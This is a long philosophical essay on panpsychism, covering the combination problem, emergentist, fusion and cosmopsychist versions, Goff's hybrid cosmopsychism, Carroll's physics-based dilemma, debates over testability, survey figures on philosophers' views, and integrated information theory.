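This is an objection to the internal consistency of constitutive Russellian panpsychism, the most attractive form of panpsychism because it could let experience affect the body without violating causal closure. If the four claims are inconsistent, learning more about microexperience won't solve the problem. People who hold this view have to give up part of the theory or deny something that seems plainly true. A parallel argument applies to constitutive Russellian panprotopsychism, with its special properties in place of microexperience.

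For example, suppose you are looking at the centre of a red square on a white wall. You experience a single shape with four straight sides, filled with the same red throughout. The cells that first process the left half of the square are in your brain's right hemisphere, and those that process the right half are in the left. They lie in a folded sheet of tissue, where the spot you are looking at takes up far more room than the areas around it. Later stages of vision handle features such as shape and colour separately, and the brain then binds them together, as Papineau describes. All this activity consists of brief electrical pulses in many separate cells. If microexperiences fit together as the particles do, it is hard to see why you would experience a square instead of something split, distorted and full of gaps.

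Stoljar replies that the structure belongs to what the experience represents, so an experience of a square needn't be square, any more than the word "square" is. This is true of shape, but Chalmers points out that experiences also resemble one another in an orderly way. Seeing one shade of red is more like seeing a slightly different red than like seeing green, and this order is part of the structure of experience, whatever the experiences represent. Mass, by contrast, varies only along a single scale.

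Panpsychists could also say that inner natures have more structure than the physical properties they underlie. Chalmers grants that this is possible, but finds it hard to see how the extra structure could be enough to turn something laid out like a brain into something laid out like a visual field.

### Does experience follow information?

Chalmers thinks the best reply is that "large-scale physical structure" can mean two things. In a narrow sense, it covers only what physicists would mention, such as the positions of masses and charges. In a broad sense, it includes everything those facts make up, including the way a brain represents information. A computer may store a photograph of a square in pieces all over a disk, but its software keeps track of which dots are next to which. Similarly, the brain uses signals from both hemispheres to represent a single square. Our experience could then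 differ from the brain's narrow physical structure but still match the structure of its information, and the four claims would no longer contradict one another.

Chalmers thinks the structure of the visual field clearly corresponds to information in the brain, but he is much less sure that a constitutive panpsychist can explain why. On the Russellian view, the masses of a brain's particles make up the brain's mass, so the inner natures of those masses should together make up the inner nature of the brain's mass. We would expect the resulting experience to have the structure of physical properties like mass. Information is a less basic and somewhat arbitrary feature of what the particles do, so it is unclear why their experiences should combine according to it.

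Goff accepts that there may be both experiences that follow information and experiences that follow mass and charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a brain contains much more consciousness than we usually assume, some corresponding to its more basic structures and some, including your own experience, to its less basic ones. This view is coherent, but it doesn't answer Chalmers's question of why microexperiences should give rise to experiences that follow information at all. It also needs an account of how these experiences relate to the ones that follow mass and charge, because otherwise the two kinds may compete to cause the same movements.

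Roelofs's idea that microexperiences run together may help a little, because information determines which of them you can tell apart. That could explain why you don't notice individual ions. But running them together removes detail, and it doesn't obviously join the two halves of the square in the right order. Roelofs treats why experiences should combine in this way as a separate question.

A new law of nature would be enough to produce the colours and shapes we experience. Under such a law, whenever a brain represents information with a certain structure, an experience with the same structure might occur. Chalmers had suggested in *The Conscious Mind* that experiences might combine according to information, and he still thinks something like this may be the only workable option for panpsychists. But constitutive panpsychism requires such a principle to follow from the nature of microexperience,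 and he finds it hard to see how it could do so without being an extra law. If it is an extra law, microexperience doesn't ground our experience, and panpsychists are left with the emergent version, which has difficulty explaining how pain can move your hand. A dualist could adopt the same law without supposing that particles experience anything.

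## Versions of panpsychism that give up combination

Panpsychists don't have to believe that the experiences of particles make up ours. Those who reject this claim don't need to explain how separate experiences could add up to a new one, but they still need to explain where our experience comes from. Some think that particles produce it under a law of nature. Others think that it belongs to some fundamental physical thing in the brain, or that it derives from the experience of the whole universe.

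### Layered emergence

Gregg Rosenberg and Godehard Brüntrup have each defended a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls layered emergentism. On this view, when conscious particles form something like a working brain, a new subject appears and exists alongside the particles that produce and sustain it. The particles keep their own experiences, and the new subject has others, such as your toothache. James objected that only some curious law could bring this about, but layered emergentists accept such laws. They can also accept that panpsychist zombies are possible, because such beings could exist in a universe without the law, just as planets could move differently in a universe with weaker gravity.

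In *Causality and the Combination Problem*, Rosenberg (2012) treats combination as a question about nature rather than a conceptual puzzle, and thinks a new view of causation answers it.

The view resembles that of the British emergentists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who thought that new fundamental things and forces appear when matter reaches a certain complexity. One drawback is that the world then contains a fundamental subject for every conscious person and animal, in addition to all the particles. It is also unclear what these subjects do. Mørch (2022), in *The fusion view of mental combination (and how IIT can help)*, explains why this is especially awkward for Russellians, who think experience has effects by being the inner nature of some physical structure. The large-scale structure of a brain is nothing beyond its small-scale structure, and microexperiences are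 already the inner nature of that, so no structure is left for a new experience to be the inner nature of.

In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff answers that the brain still has large-scale causal patterns, and that an emergent experience could be a second inner nature of those patterns, alongside the microexperiences. This is coherent, but the patterns would be the same without the second inner nature, so the emergent experience would be a redundant cause.

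Rosenberg avoids redundancy by allowing larger subjects a small influence on lower-level things. Your pain then has an effect that your particles would not have had by themselves, and scientists could in principle detect the difference.

### Papineau's evidence

Papineau thinks they would have detected it by now. In 2001 he published a detailed defence of causal closure, which the philosopher Sophie Gibb sets out in *Physical Determinability*. He had originally thought that the conservation of energy was enough to prove closure, because a mind seems unable to add a push if the total amount of energy never changes. But a mind could have its own energy and exchange it with the body, as a stretched spring exchanges energy with a weight, and the total would stay the same. So Papineau needed evidence that no such mental energy exists.

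He offered two arguments. The first is that forces that look special have typically turned out to come from a few basic physical forces. The second is that any special forces inside living bodies should have been detected by now, yet researchers who studied nerves and cells in detail found only familiar physical forces.

Failing to find something isn't always good evidence that it doesn't exist. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, give the example of someone who has never seen bats in the cellar but has only been down there in the daytime. Physiologists may likewise have looked for special mental causes in the wrong place. Montero and Papineau reply that no other kind of empirical investigation has found such causes either, though they admit that the inference could still be wrong. It seems a good inference against any sizeable force.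 Nobody has measured the forces on every ion in a working brain, so an emergent panpsychist can still propose an influence too small for anyone to have noticed, but better instruments would leave less and less room for it.

Gibb objects to Papineau that even if minds have no energy of their own, it doesn't follow that physical causes are always enough. C. D. Broad suggested that a mind might prompt transfers of energy within the brain without supplying any. E. J. Lowe pointed out that many separate chains of neural events lead to a single bodily movement, and thought that the mind explains why they converge, although it acts on none of them. Gibb proposes that mental events stop things that would otherwise have prevented the movement, just as a guard who stops a saboteur from cutting a cable helps to keep the lights on without supplying any electricity.

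These proposals show that conservation of energy alone doesn't establish causal closure, but they do less to answer the argument from physiology. If a mind redistributed energy or removed an obstacle, some neuron would behave differently than it would under the known forces alone.

Goff, following Mørch, raises a different doubt. Even if neuroscientists never find a gap in the physical causes of what we do, it doesn't follow that all those causes are particles. If your pain were a physical state of your whole brain, with powers that don't come entirely from the brain's parts, a chain of causes could run through the pain without a gap. That is a fair point about gaps, but Papineau's argument from basic forces still counts against the proposal. The forces that physicists know act between very small things, so a power belonging to a whole brain would be an addition to the list.

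### Is this less radical than emergence from unconscious matter?

Emergent panpsychists say that their new laws are easier to accept than laws by which experience arises from wholly unconscious matter, because what emerges is the same kind of thing as what it emerges from. Goff also thinks that even emergent panpsychism is simpler and more unified than dualism, because it posits only experiential properties, whereas dualism posits two fundamentally different kinds of property.

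Seager (2010) is more skeptical in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*. He thinks that brute emergence, as Broad and others proposed it, is coherent. But avoiding it was one of the main reasons for becoming a panpsychist. If we allow it, consciousness could emerge directly from matter that feels nothing, and we wouldn't need to attribute feelings to electrons.

Whether Seager is right depends on the content of the law. Suppose it links a certain physical state of the brain to a toothache. The law would then work equally well if the particles felt nothing, and their experiences would resemble yours without helping to explain the toothache. The theory would keep the simplicity that Goff describes, which concerns how many kinds of thing there are, but the toothache would be as brute as it is for a dualist. For the particles' experiences to help explain yours, emergent panpsychists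 need a law that makes what you feel depend on what the particles feel.

### Fusion

Seager proposes that small experiences turn into a large one, a process he calls combinatorial infusion. The large experience gets its character from the small ones and replaces them, and the relation between them is intelligible rather than brute.

Seager suggests that a conscious mind is a "large simple", something extensive that has no parts, and his model for this is a black hole. Almost any kind of matter can collapse to form a black hole, and according to the classical theory the result has only three properties: mass, electric charge and angular momentum (roughly, how much it spins). It has no parts, and the things that went into it no longer exist separately. The properties of the collapsing matter and the laws of gravity determine this outcome, so it involves no magic.

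Fusion avoids James's objection because the hundred feelings no longer exist once the new one forms. It is also consistent with Coleman's "fight to the death", in which two points of view can't both survive becoming one. And it leaves only one mind in each head. Seager notes that all of him except some 100,000 scattered neurons would be conscious if it existed by itself, so it is puzzling that this part isn't a second person inside him. If his brain has fused, the part has no consciousness of its own.

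Mørch defends a similar view, on which particles lose their individual consciousness when they come together in particular ways, and only the whole is conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fused brain has no parts on Seager's version, while on Mørch's the parts still exist but now depend on the brain, instead of the brain depending on them. She thinks fusion solves two problems that layered emergence doesn't. Your experience can't be a redundant cause, because it replaces the microexperiences as the inner nature of the brain's matter. It also doesn't come from nothing, because the earlier experiences turn into it.

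Physicists, however, find no sign of fusion. A sodium ion in your brain obeys the same laws as one in a glass of salt water. Mørch herself points out that we would expect the ion in your brain to behave differently if fusion had given it a new inner nature or made it depend on your brain. Goff puts the same worry as a dilemma. If fusion changes the properties of the brain's matter, fused brains should obey different laws. If it doesn't, the new subject has the experiences the particles already had, and these seem to have the wrong structure to be an experience of seeing a red square.

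A fusionist might answer that a very different experience can play exactly the same physical role as the old one. But the fusionist would then concede much of Howell's objection to Russellian monism, that how an experience feels makes no difference to its effects.

Seager accepts that little in the brain looks like physical fusion, and suggests that experiences could fuse while the brain did something more ordinary, such as firing many neurons in synchrony. This avoids the objection but weakens the analogy with black holes. Astronomers can tell a black hole from a star, and physicists can calculate a black hole's mass and charge from what went into it. Nobody can do anything similar for a mind. Black holes show that a whole can replace its parts in an intelligible way, but they give us no reason to think that experiences do so.

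Fusionists also need to say when fusion happens. Mørch suggests using integrated information theory, on which a system is conscious if it is more integrated than any system that overlaps with it. *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* presents this as the physical sign of combination that fusion theories had lacked. This criterion would mark the boundaries of minds, but the particles inside them would still obey the usual laws. It also doesn't explain why fusion happens there. Mørch speculates that consciousness may come only in unities, as water comes in droplets, and that a unity may form most easily around whatever interacts most strongly.

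### A single fundamental thing in the brain

If something in your head were already fundamental and already had your experience, neither the new laws nor the lack of physical fusion would matter. Philosophers call this view identity panpsychism. In its simplest form, the view is that you are one particle. Similarly, Leibniz thought that an animal has a central monad, which represents the outside world through the countless other monads that make up the animal's body.

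If the theory is that your consciousness belongs to a single quark, it is hard to believe. The quark would have to stay in your brain for your whole life and somehow control what you say and do. All quarks of the same type are physically alike, so a Russellian should expect each of them to have an experience just like yours, including those in the Moon. Quarks also differ in far too few respects to match everything you see when you look out of a window.

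An entangled quantum system is a larger candidate. When two electrons are entangled, there is a complete description of the pair but none of either electron by itself. For instance, the pair can have a total spin of exactly zero although neither electron has a definite spin in any direction. On a common understanding, the pair is more basic than its members. According to quantum holism, part of your brain is an entangled system of this kind, a single fundamental thing with a single experience, which is yours.

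This is also the clearest case of physical fusion. It needs no extra laws because, as Seager stresses, entangled states arise under the ordinary laws of quantum mechanics. Erwin Schrödinger predicted such states before naming them in 1935.

A brain is warm and its particles constantly collide. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in a well-known 2000 paper that these conditions prevent the kind of entanglement that quantum theories of consciousness require. Seager mentions a second argument, that a brain needs stable states to represent the world reliably with noisy components, and that such states are likely to be classical and unentangled. Mørch also says that no entanglement is confined to the brain.

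Quantum holists need entanglement to spread through the right part of a brain and then stop, which is a problem even if entanglement is common. Collisions tend to entangle a system with its surroundings, and on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the only truly fundamental thing is the entangled state of the entire universe. On other interpretations, frequent collapses keep breaking entanglement up.

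Even a stable patch of entanglement might not have the structure of an experience. Its quantum state would assign values to combined arrangements of all its particles, which resembles a visual field no more than the brain's folded tissue does. A panpsychist could loosen the tie between experience and physical structure, but that tie was what allowed experience to have effects.

### The universe as the basic subject

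Some panpsychists choose to start from the whole universe. The American philosopher Jonathan Schaffer reverses most philosophers' assumption that facts about large things depend on facts about small ones. On his view, a table's atoms exist and are as they are because of the table, and everything ultimately depends on the universe as a whole. Physics gives this some support, since physicists often treat particles as local disturbances in fields that extend everywhere. Cosmopsychists add that the universe is conscious. In the constitutive version, the universe's experience is the inner nature of those fields and grounds all other experience, including yours.

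Gustav Fechner and Josiah Royce held views of this type in the nineteenth century, and Itay Shani, Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager, and Goff have developed recent versions. Cosmopsychists needn't think that the universe is God, or that it thinks or plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that its consciousness might be "a gigantic mess". In other work, Goff does ascribe goals to the universe, in order to explain why the laws of physics are suitable for life.

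Cosmopsychists don't have to combine small experiences into larger ones. According to the collection *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, they also avoid the problem of infinite decomposition. If matter divides into smaller and smaller parts without end, there are no smallest things to have the basic experiences, but there is still a universe to have them. Nagasawa and Wager think the mismatch in structure between brain and experience goes away too, because cosmopsychists don't derive the brain's large-scale structure from its smallest parts.

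But the theory so far accounts for only one subject, and there are about eight billion people. It seems conceivable that the universe has an experience matching everything physicists describe, while no part of it has a point of view of its own. The philosopher Miri Albahari named this the de-combination problem, and others call it the decomposition problem. It parallels the problem of the panpsychist zombie, but starts with one large subject instead of many small ones.

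Coleman's argument against combining points of view also seems to apply in reverse, since the universe would have both your experiences and your neighbour's. Albahari raises the related worry that if the universe has everyone's thoughts, and you believe in ghosts while your neighbour doesn't, then the universe appears to have contradictory beliefs. A cosmopsychist could say that each of us is the universe, but then you and your neighbour would be the same subject, and it would be hard to explain why you don't feel each other's toothaches.

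The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup defends a related form of idealism, on which only a single universal consciousness exists and matter is how its activity looks to us. He answers the decomposition problem by comparing people to the separate personalities of someone with a dissociative disorder. The comparison gives a reason to think one mind can divide, though in the medical case there is a brain to explain the division.

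Cosmopsychism isn't clearly an improvement, and Goff's changes of mind show how evenly matched the difficulties are. Kastrup (2020), in *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, recalls that Goff believed in one cosmic subject when they met in 2017, and says that Goff later came to think that only microscopic particles are conscious. By 2024 Goff was again defending a theory that begins with the universe.

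### Goff's dilemma and his hybrid

That theory responds to a dilemma that faces every version of panpsychism considered so far. If no new laws of nature connect basic consciousness with ours, panpsychists face an explanatory gap like physicalism's. If there are such laws, panpsychists face dualism's problem of explaining how our experience could cause anything.

Goff thinks that neither problem is quite as bad for panpsychists as it is for their rivals. The gap between a particle's experience and yours is arguably smaller than the one between neurons and pain, because we think of both sides as ways of feeling. But he takes the dilemma seriously enough to propose a way out, which he calls hybrid cosmopsychism:

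1. The universe has one immensely complex experience, which is the inner nature of the fields that physicists describe.
2. A basic law brings a new subject into existence wherever part of the universe, such as a working brain, meets a certain exact condition.
3. The new subject has no new experiences. Instead, some of the experience in its region stops belonging to the universe and starts belonging to the subject.
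4. Another basic law thins this experience out, so that the subject receives only those aspects that match the information in its brain.
5. When the subject ceases to exist, perhaps at death, its experience returns to the universe.

To explain the third step, Goff imagines a witch who transfers her headaches to a passer-by. The passer-by gets the very headache she had, not just a similar one. Thinning is like dividing a view of a lake, trees and birds so that one person is left with the lake and another has the trees and the birds.

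Goff starts with the universe rather than particles because a new subject that took over the experiences of particles would have a great many tiny feelings at once, with nothing to relate them. Suppose your brain produced a pain, an itch, a buzzing sound and several other feelings in places that happened to form a circle. You would have all those feelings without experiencing a circle. On Goff's view, the universe's experience already contains the relations between things, so a law can extract a simpler pattern from it.

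The new laws are supposed to deal with one side of the dilemma. We can conceive of a conscious universe without people's minds, but not if its laws guarantee such minds under certain conditions and those conditions occur. The transfer is supposed to deal with the other side, because the same experiences, in the same places, go on playing the same physical roles. A brain with a subject therefore obeys exactly the laws it would have obeyed without one. Albahari's worry about contradictory beliefs also no longer applies, because the universe never has the thinned-out kind of experience that makes up human thought.

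The proposal closes the gap, but a dualist can close it in the same way. Nobody can conceive of a situation where there is a working brain and a law that such brains come with pain, but no pain. Goff lets us use basic laws when we deduce our experience, and by that standard dualism never had a gap. He has moved further from the original hope of explaining our minds by simpler consciousness alone.

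Goff's laws may also have to be very complicated. He once argued that no one would accept a basic law about an exact arrangement of particles in a brain, but he now needs a law that selects, from everything happening inside a skull, just the aspects that correspond to seeing a red square. He leaves the content of the laws to future science and illustrates them with integrated information theory. If some simple quantity did the selecting, this objection would be much weaker, but the qualities would still need explaining. The new subject receives only what was already there, so the taste of mint must be an aspect of the fields' experience, and the palette problem arises again at the scale of the universe.

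The remaining difficulty is whether subjects cause anything. Goff considers the objection that the universe's experiences do all the causing and subjects do none. He replies that if experiences can't exist without subjects, they can't cause anything without subjects either. This shows that your toothache can move your hand to your jaw only if some subject has it. It doesn't show that it matters whether that subject is you or the universe, and his answer to the problem of causal closure requires that it doesn't matter.

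So the hybrid avoids both problems as Goff states them, and it gives pain a better claim to cause things than layered emergence does. But on the hybrid, the existence of the person in pain has no effect. If the two laws had never held, the same hands would have moved to the same jaws and the same mouths would have said "I am conscious", even though only the universe would have been conscious.

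## Whether panpsychism explains or predicts anything

The suspicion that Goff's extra subjects do nothing is one case of a broader complaint about panpsychism. Critics think that even if the view is consistent, it doesn't help us understand consciousness and we can't find out whether it is true.

### Does it only move the mystery?

The biologist Jerry Coyne complained in *Panpsychism again?* (2021), on his website Why Evolution Is True, that the view "fobs the problem of consciousness onto molecules". We would then have to explain how a molecule can be conscious as well as how a brain can.

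"Panhousism", a parody on which everything is slightly a house, illustrates the same point. We explain how a tree becomes a cabin by describing how builders stacked the logs and added a roof, not by saying that the tree was slightly house-like all along.

Panpsychists can reply that experience, unlike a house or a gene, isn't just something that does a certain job. Scientists are also sometimes right to stop trying to explain a property and treat it as basic. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electromagnetism mechanically, but their successors came to treat electric charge as fundamental.

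But physicists have rules for combining charges. A sodium ion has eleven protons and ten electrons, so its total charge is that of one proton, and they can calculate how strongly a nearby chloride ion will attract it. Nobody can work out anything about the experience of a larger thing from the experiences of those twenty-one particles. If panpsychists had a rule for doing so, "it was conscious all along" would be no more of a relabelling than "it was charged all along". Until they do, the objection that they only relabel consciousness is fair, and it amounts to the combination problem.

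Goff used to agree, arguing in *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* that the view can't explain the kind of consciousness we had reason to believe in to begin with. More recently, in Nautilus' *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism*, he has said its main attraction is that it gives consciousness a place in a general theory of reality, which any true theory must do because we know that consciousness is real. This aim is more modest, but dualism and panprotopsychism can also give consciousness a place, so the case for panpsychism depends on ruling out those views. That is why Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (X) Why I am not a panpsychist*, calls it another "what else?" argument.

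Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness everywhere?*, illustrates the complaint with a story from Frankish about a conversation between Goff and Dennett. Goff told Dennett that panpsychism contradicted nothing in his work and only added an extra dimension, the inner nature of the processes he described. Dennett asked whether there was any grant money for this extra work. When Goff said there was quite a lot, Dennett thought that sounded attractive, "because there's no work to do!"

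Veit also compares panpsychism to "chmess", Dennett's name for an imaginary game that differs slightly from chess. People could prove any number of truths about chmess, but hardly anyone would have a reason to care. The comparison is apt because Goff accepts everything scientists have found. Veit compares panpsychism with creationism too, because he thinks both treat an unfinished science as a failed one. That seems unfair, since creationists reject biologists' findings, which Goff accepts.

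### Carroll's dilemma

The American physicist Sean Carroll thinks that panpsychists must either contradict physics or add nothing to it. His paper *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* starts from the Core Theory, which combines the standard account of particles and forces with Einstein's account of gravity for places where gravity is weak. The theory leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, but experiments have confirmed it for interactions in which particles exchange up to about a hundred billion electronvolts, and chemical reactions in living things involve less than a hundred. For the theory to fail in a brain, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of more than a billion.

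A theory of consciousness can change the equations of the Core Theory or leave them alone. Suppose a panpsychist changes them by adding that an electron can be happy or sad. Physicists calculate how electrons scatter off one another by adding up contributions from every state an electron can be in, including its two spin states. Two possible moods would double the number of states, and the results would clearly disagree with experiments. If every electron is always happy, the calculations come out right, but the happiness makes no difference to what electrons do.

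Carroll also considers laws that apply only to complicated systems such as brains, which collider experiments don't rule out because they involve only a few particles. But in the Core Theory, the behaviour of a field at one point depends only on the fields at that point. An electron that behaved differently because of the complexity of the brain around it would break this principle. A brain is also not an extreme environment by the standards of particle physics. If we divide it into cubes whose sides are the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in particle physics, there is less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

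The panpsychist's other choice is to leave the equations of physics unchanged. In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll compares a purely physical world with one that is fundamentally made of consciousness but whose particles behave identically. People in both worlds fall in love and write books about the hard problem for the same physical reasons. Carroll concludes that the consciousness in the second world doesn't explain anyone's behavior there, and so isn't the consciousness we were trying to explain.

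In *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to critics, Goff gives the Russellian answer that charge *is* a form of consciousness, so the Core Theory already describes what experiences do. He thinks physicists are like people who play chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. Carroll had objected that a particle's charge never changes, whereas conscious states do. Goff replied that a very simple mind could have a single, unchanging experience. In a comment reproduced in Conscience and Consciousness' *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?*, he compares physics to an economic model. One of the model's symbols refers to real labour, so real labour isn't an addition to the model.

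Carroll responds by imagining two identical cups on two tables of the same shape, one wooden and one iron. The iron does hold up its cup, but someone wondering why cups don't fall through tables would learn no more from the iron table than from the wooden one. Goff disagrees in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021). He points out that the same program can run on different computers, but this doesn't mean that the hardware in any of them does nothing.

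Goff and Carroll seem to be answering different questions. Goff is right that whatever a table consists of holds up the cup, and Carroll is right that we can explain why the cup stays up without knowing which material it is. But Carroll's point applies equally to the physicalist's table. If electrons have an inner nature at all, a non-experiential one explains their behaviour no better than an experiential one would. His comparison shows that behaviour can't settle which kind they have. This helps physicalism only if a world can exist without inner natures, as structuralists believe.

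Goff also defends the other choice, on which a whole brain has powers of its own. He describes a superintelligence that knows everything about the particles in his brain and uses the Core Theory to predict where they will be a moment later. If brains have such powers, some of its predictions will be false. Goff denies that this modifies the Core Theory, because the theory would still fully describe what particles and fields can do by themselves. Carroll thinks this is impossible, since the Core Theory makes a specific prediction for any brain, and we must accept the prediction or change the theory. Carroll is right on the main point, because some particles would not be where the Core Theory predicts, whether we call the new power a modification or a supplement.

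### Evidence for something nobody can observe

Failing to observe something counts against a theory only if the theory implies that we should have observed it. If physicists predict that a particle will appear in a certain experiment and it doesn't, they have a reason to doubt the prediction. Panpsychists don't predict that anyone will observe feelings in a rock, so the frequent objection that nobody has found consciousness outside a living brain doesn't count against their theory. In *Can Panpsychism be Tested and Does It Matter?*, Goff replies to this objection that nobody has observed consciousness inside a brain either.

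This is correct, but it protects the view by separating it from observation. In an exchange of letters with Goff, the philosopher and biologist Massimo Pigliucci wrote that once data can't decide between theories, they become pointless, "just another clever intellectual game" (quoted in Why Evolution Is True, *Even more on panpsychism*, 2020).

Goff replies, as he does to illusionists, that our own consciousness is a datum, although not a public one. He thinks this makes consciousness unlike everything else that scientists can't see. They believe in quantum wave functions to explain what they observe, whereas consciousness is itself what we want to explain. When someone suggested to Goff that nobody can observe dinosaurs either, he answered that all our evidence for them, such as fossils, is public.

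The reply works for your own toothache but not for an electron's experience, because nobody is immediately aware of what an electron feels, if it feels anything. Panpsychists suppose that electrons have experience in order to explain something else, just as physicists suppose that there are wave functions. We should therefore judge the supposition as we judge others, by how much it explains and how simple it is. If panpsychists could show how our experience follows from that of particles, our consciousness would be good evidence for their view. They have not yet shown this, so the evidence is much weaker, and their case depends mostly on simplicity.

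Roelofs (2021), in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?*, accepts that panpsychism isn't a scientific hypothesis but denies that it conflicts with science. That seems the best description of the constitutive version. Other versions include laws that connect physical states with experiences. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) asks how anyone could state or confirm such a law, and from whose perspective. A scientist can record a volunteer's brain activity and reports of experience, but particles can't give such reports.

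Versions of panpsychism on which experience changes the behaviour of matter are easier to test. William James noticed that harmful things, such as burns, tend to hurt, and that beneficial things tend to feel pleasant. If feelings had no effects, natural selection couldn't have favoured one feeling over another, and this match would be a strange coincidence. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) takes James's argument and the arguments for panpsychism to suggest that there are new laws of motion connected with consciousness. Physicists have seen no dramatic anomalies in living creatures, so any such effects must be very subtle. The paper mentions a proposal to look for them as departures from quantum theory in a quantum computer.

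### Veit and Goff on the blind neuroscientist

In February 2026, Veit published an essay arguing against Goff's view that science can't fully explain consciousness. Goff replied in the comments, and they argued for five days. That December, Veit collected the exchange in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (2026) and judged that neither of them had really won.

Goff began by denying that introspection is infallible and that we know from the inside what consciousness is like in every creature, two claims he thought Veit had wrongly ascribed to him. His argument needed only a version of the Mary thought experiment, in which Mary is a neuroscientist who is blind from birth and so, he said, will never know what it is like to see red.

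Veit answered that she would learn *something* about it, since a blind scientist who understands colour vision surely knows more about it than a blind person who has never read about it. Researchers such as Donald Griffin, who studied how bats navigate by echoes, likewise know more than most of us about what it is like to be a bat. Goff agreed that she could learn a great deal about the structure of colour experience, but asked whether she would know its quality.

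Both can be right up to this point, because she might know that orange looks more like red than like green without knowing how any of them looks. Veit's main challenge was a dilemma. If scientists never reach the inner nature of anything, they haven't explained lightning or digestion either. If they have explained those things, then science sometimes tells us what things fundamentally are, and it might do the same for consciousness. A panpsychist can answer that we only wanted to explain what lightning and genes do, so not knowing their inner nature leaves no gap.

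Veit thinks consciousness evolved to help animals make difficult trade-offs, and in the essay he argued that bad feelings feel bad because this gave animals an advantage. A commenter in the thread objected that this explains how such feelings arose but presupposes that they feel like something. The objection has some force, since natural selection can favour creatures that feel pain when burned only if something can feel pain in the first place. But it supports dualism as much as panpsychism. Even if Goff were right about the blind neuroscientist, he would have shown only that physical science leaves something out, and he would still need a separate argument that electrons have it.

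### The incredulous stare

Some people reject panpsychism simply because they can't believe it. The philosopher David Lewis, who held that other possible worlds are as real as ours, reported that colleagues responded to his theory with an "incredulous stare", which he admitted he couldn't refute. *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being* (Roelofs and Buchanan 2018) is an attempt to explain the thinking behind the same reaction to panpsychism.

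They find that we rank things by how confident we are that they are conscious, and they name this ranking after the old European idea of a great chain of being. We are certain that awake adults are conscious, and nearly as certain about dogs, babies and dreaming people. We are unsure about fish and flies, doubt that trees, jellyfish or people in dreamless sleep are conscious, and rule out rocks and tables.

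We can give reasons for each judgement. Rocks, for example, don't learn or respond flexibly to their surroundings. But the usual reason for treating learning as a sign of consciousness is that the things we think are conscious tend to learn and the rest don't. The judgements support one another, and little outside the ranking supports them all. Roelofs and Buchanan recommend two ways to accommodate the ranking rather than discard it.

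Panpsychists can remove much of the conflict with our intuitive ranking of what is conscious by holding that few large things are conscious, so that tables and rocks have no experience of their own. They then need a principle that separates brains from tables. They can also suppose that the ranking tracks certain forms of consciousness and not consciousness itself. When we wonder whether a fly is conscious, perhaps we want to know whether it has the sort of experience that comes with perceiving and wanting things. An electron could then have experience without having the sort we were looking for. Roelofs and Buchanan think this removes the conflict entirely. It explains why panpsychism would seem absurd even if it were true, but it gives us no reason to think that it is true.

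Strange consequences count against a theory, but nearly all of panpsychism's rivals have them too. If only some particles have experience, a copy of you made from antimatter might feel nothing. If pain is one particular state of a human brain, an octopus with a very different brain might never be in pain.

Bourget and Chalmers' *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports their 2020 survey of philosophers from around the world who publish in English. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. Of those who answered the question about the mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32.1% towards non-physicalism, with the rest undecided or preferring something else. Goff's *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021) uses a more specific question to divide the non-physicalists into about three-quarters dualists and one-quarter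 panpsychists, which makes panpsychists roughly 8% of the whole.

Only 24.4% of respondents thought that zombies are metaphysically possible, while 36.5% thought them conceivable but impossible and 16.4% thought them inconceivable. The usual case for panpsychism therefore starts from a minority view. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, so the exact figures may not be representative.

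### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is the closest thing to a panpsychism that experimenters can test. Its supporters begin with features they think every experience has, such as being unified and having definite limits, and ask what a physical system must be like to have those features. They answer that its parts must affect one another in a way that can't be captured by describing each part separately. They call the amount of this integration phi (Φ).

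Suppose two switches can each be on or off, and at every tick each takes the position the other had a tick earlier. If you know their present positions, you know which of four possible arrangements comes next, which is two bits of information. If we cut the connections and set each switch at random, knowing the present arrangement no longer helps you predict the next one. The cut has destroyed two bits, so Φ is 2 on a simplified version of the measure. If each switch had kept its own position instead, there would have been no connections to cut, and Φ would be 0. A system with more parts can be cut in many ways, and theorists look for the cut that destroys the least information, because a system that we can divide without loss isn't really one thing.

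Under the exclusion rule, only the system with the highest Φ among any overlapping systems is conscious. When Anna and Ben talk, their words connect their brains a little, so the pair has some Φ, but each brain has far more. There are therefore two minds and no third one made of both. The visual areas of Anna's brain have no separate mind either, if her brain as a whole has more Φ than they do. If surgeons joined the two brains with more and more nerve fibres, the pair's Φ would at some point exceed that of each brain, and a single new subject would abruptly replace Anna and Ben.

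Integrated information theory fits some of the evidence about consciousness. According to *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, is low in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and during epileptic seizures, when people are unconscious. It is also low in the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little or nothing to experience.

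Roelofs and Buchanan note that integrated information theory also implies that almost all free-floating atoms and molecules are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, under the theory, certain simple grids of logic gates would be more conscious than people, and he took this as a refutation. Tononi accepted that such grids are conscious.

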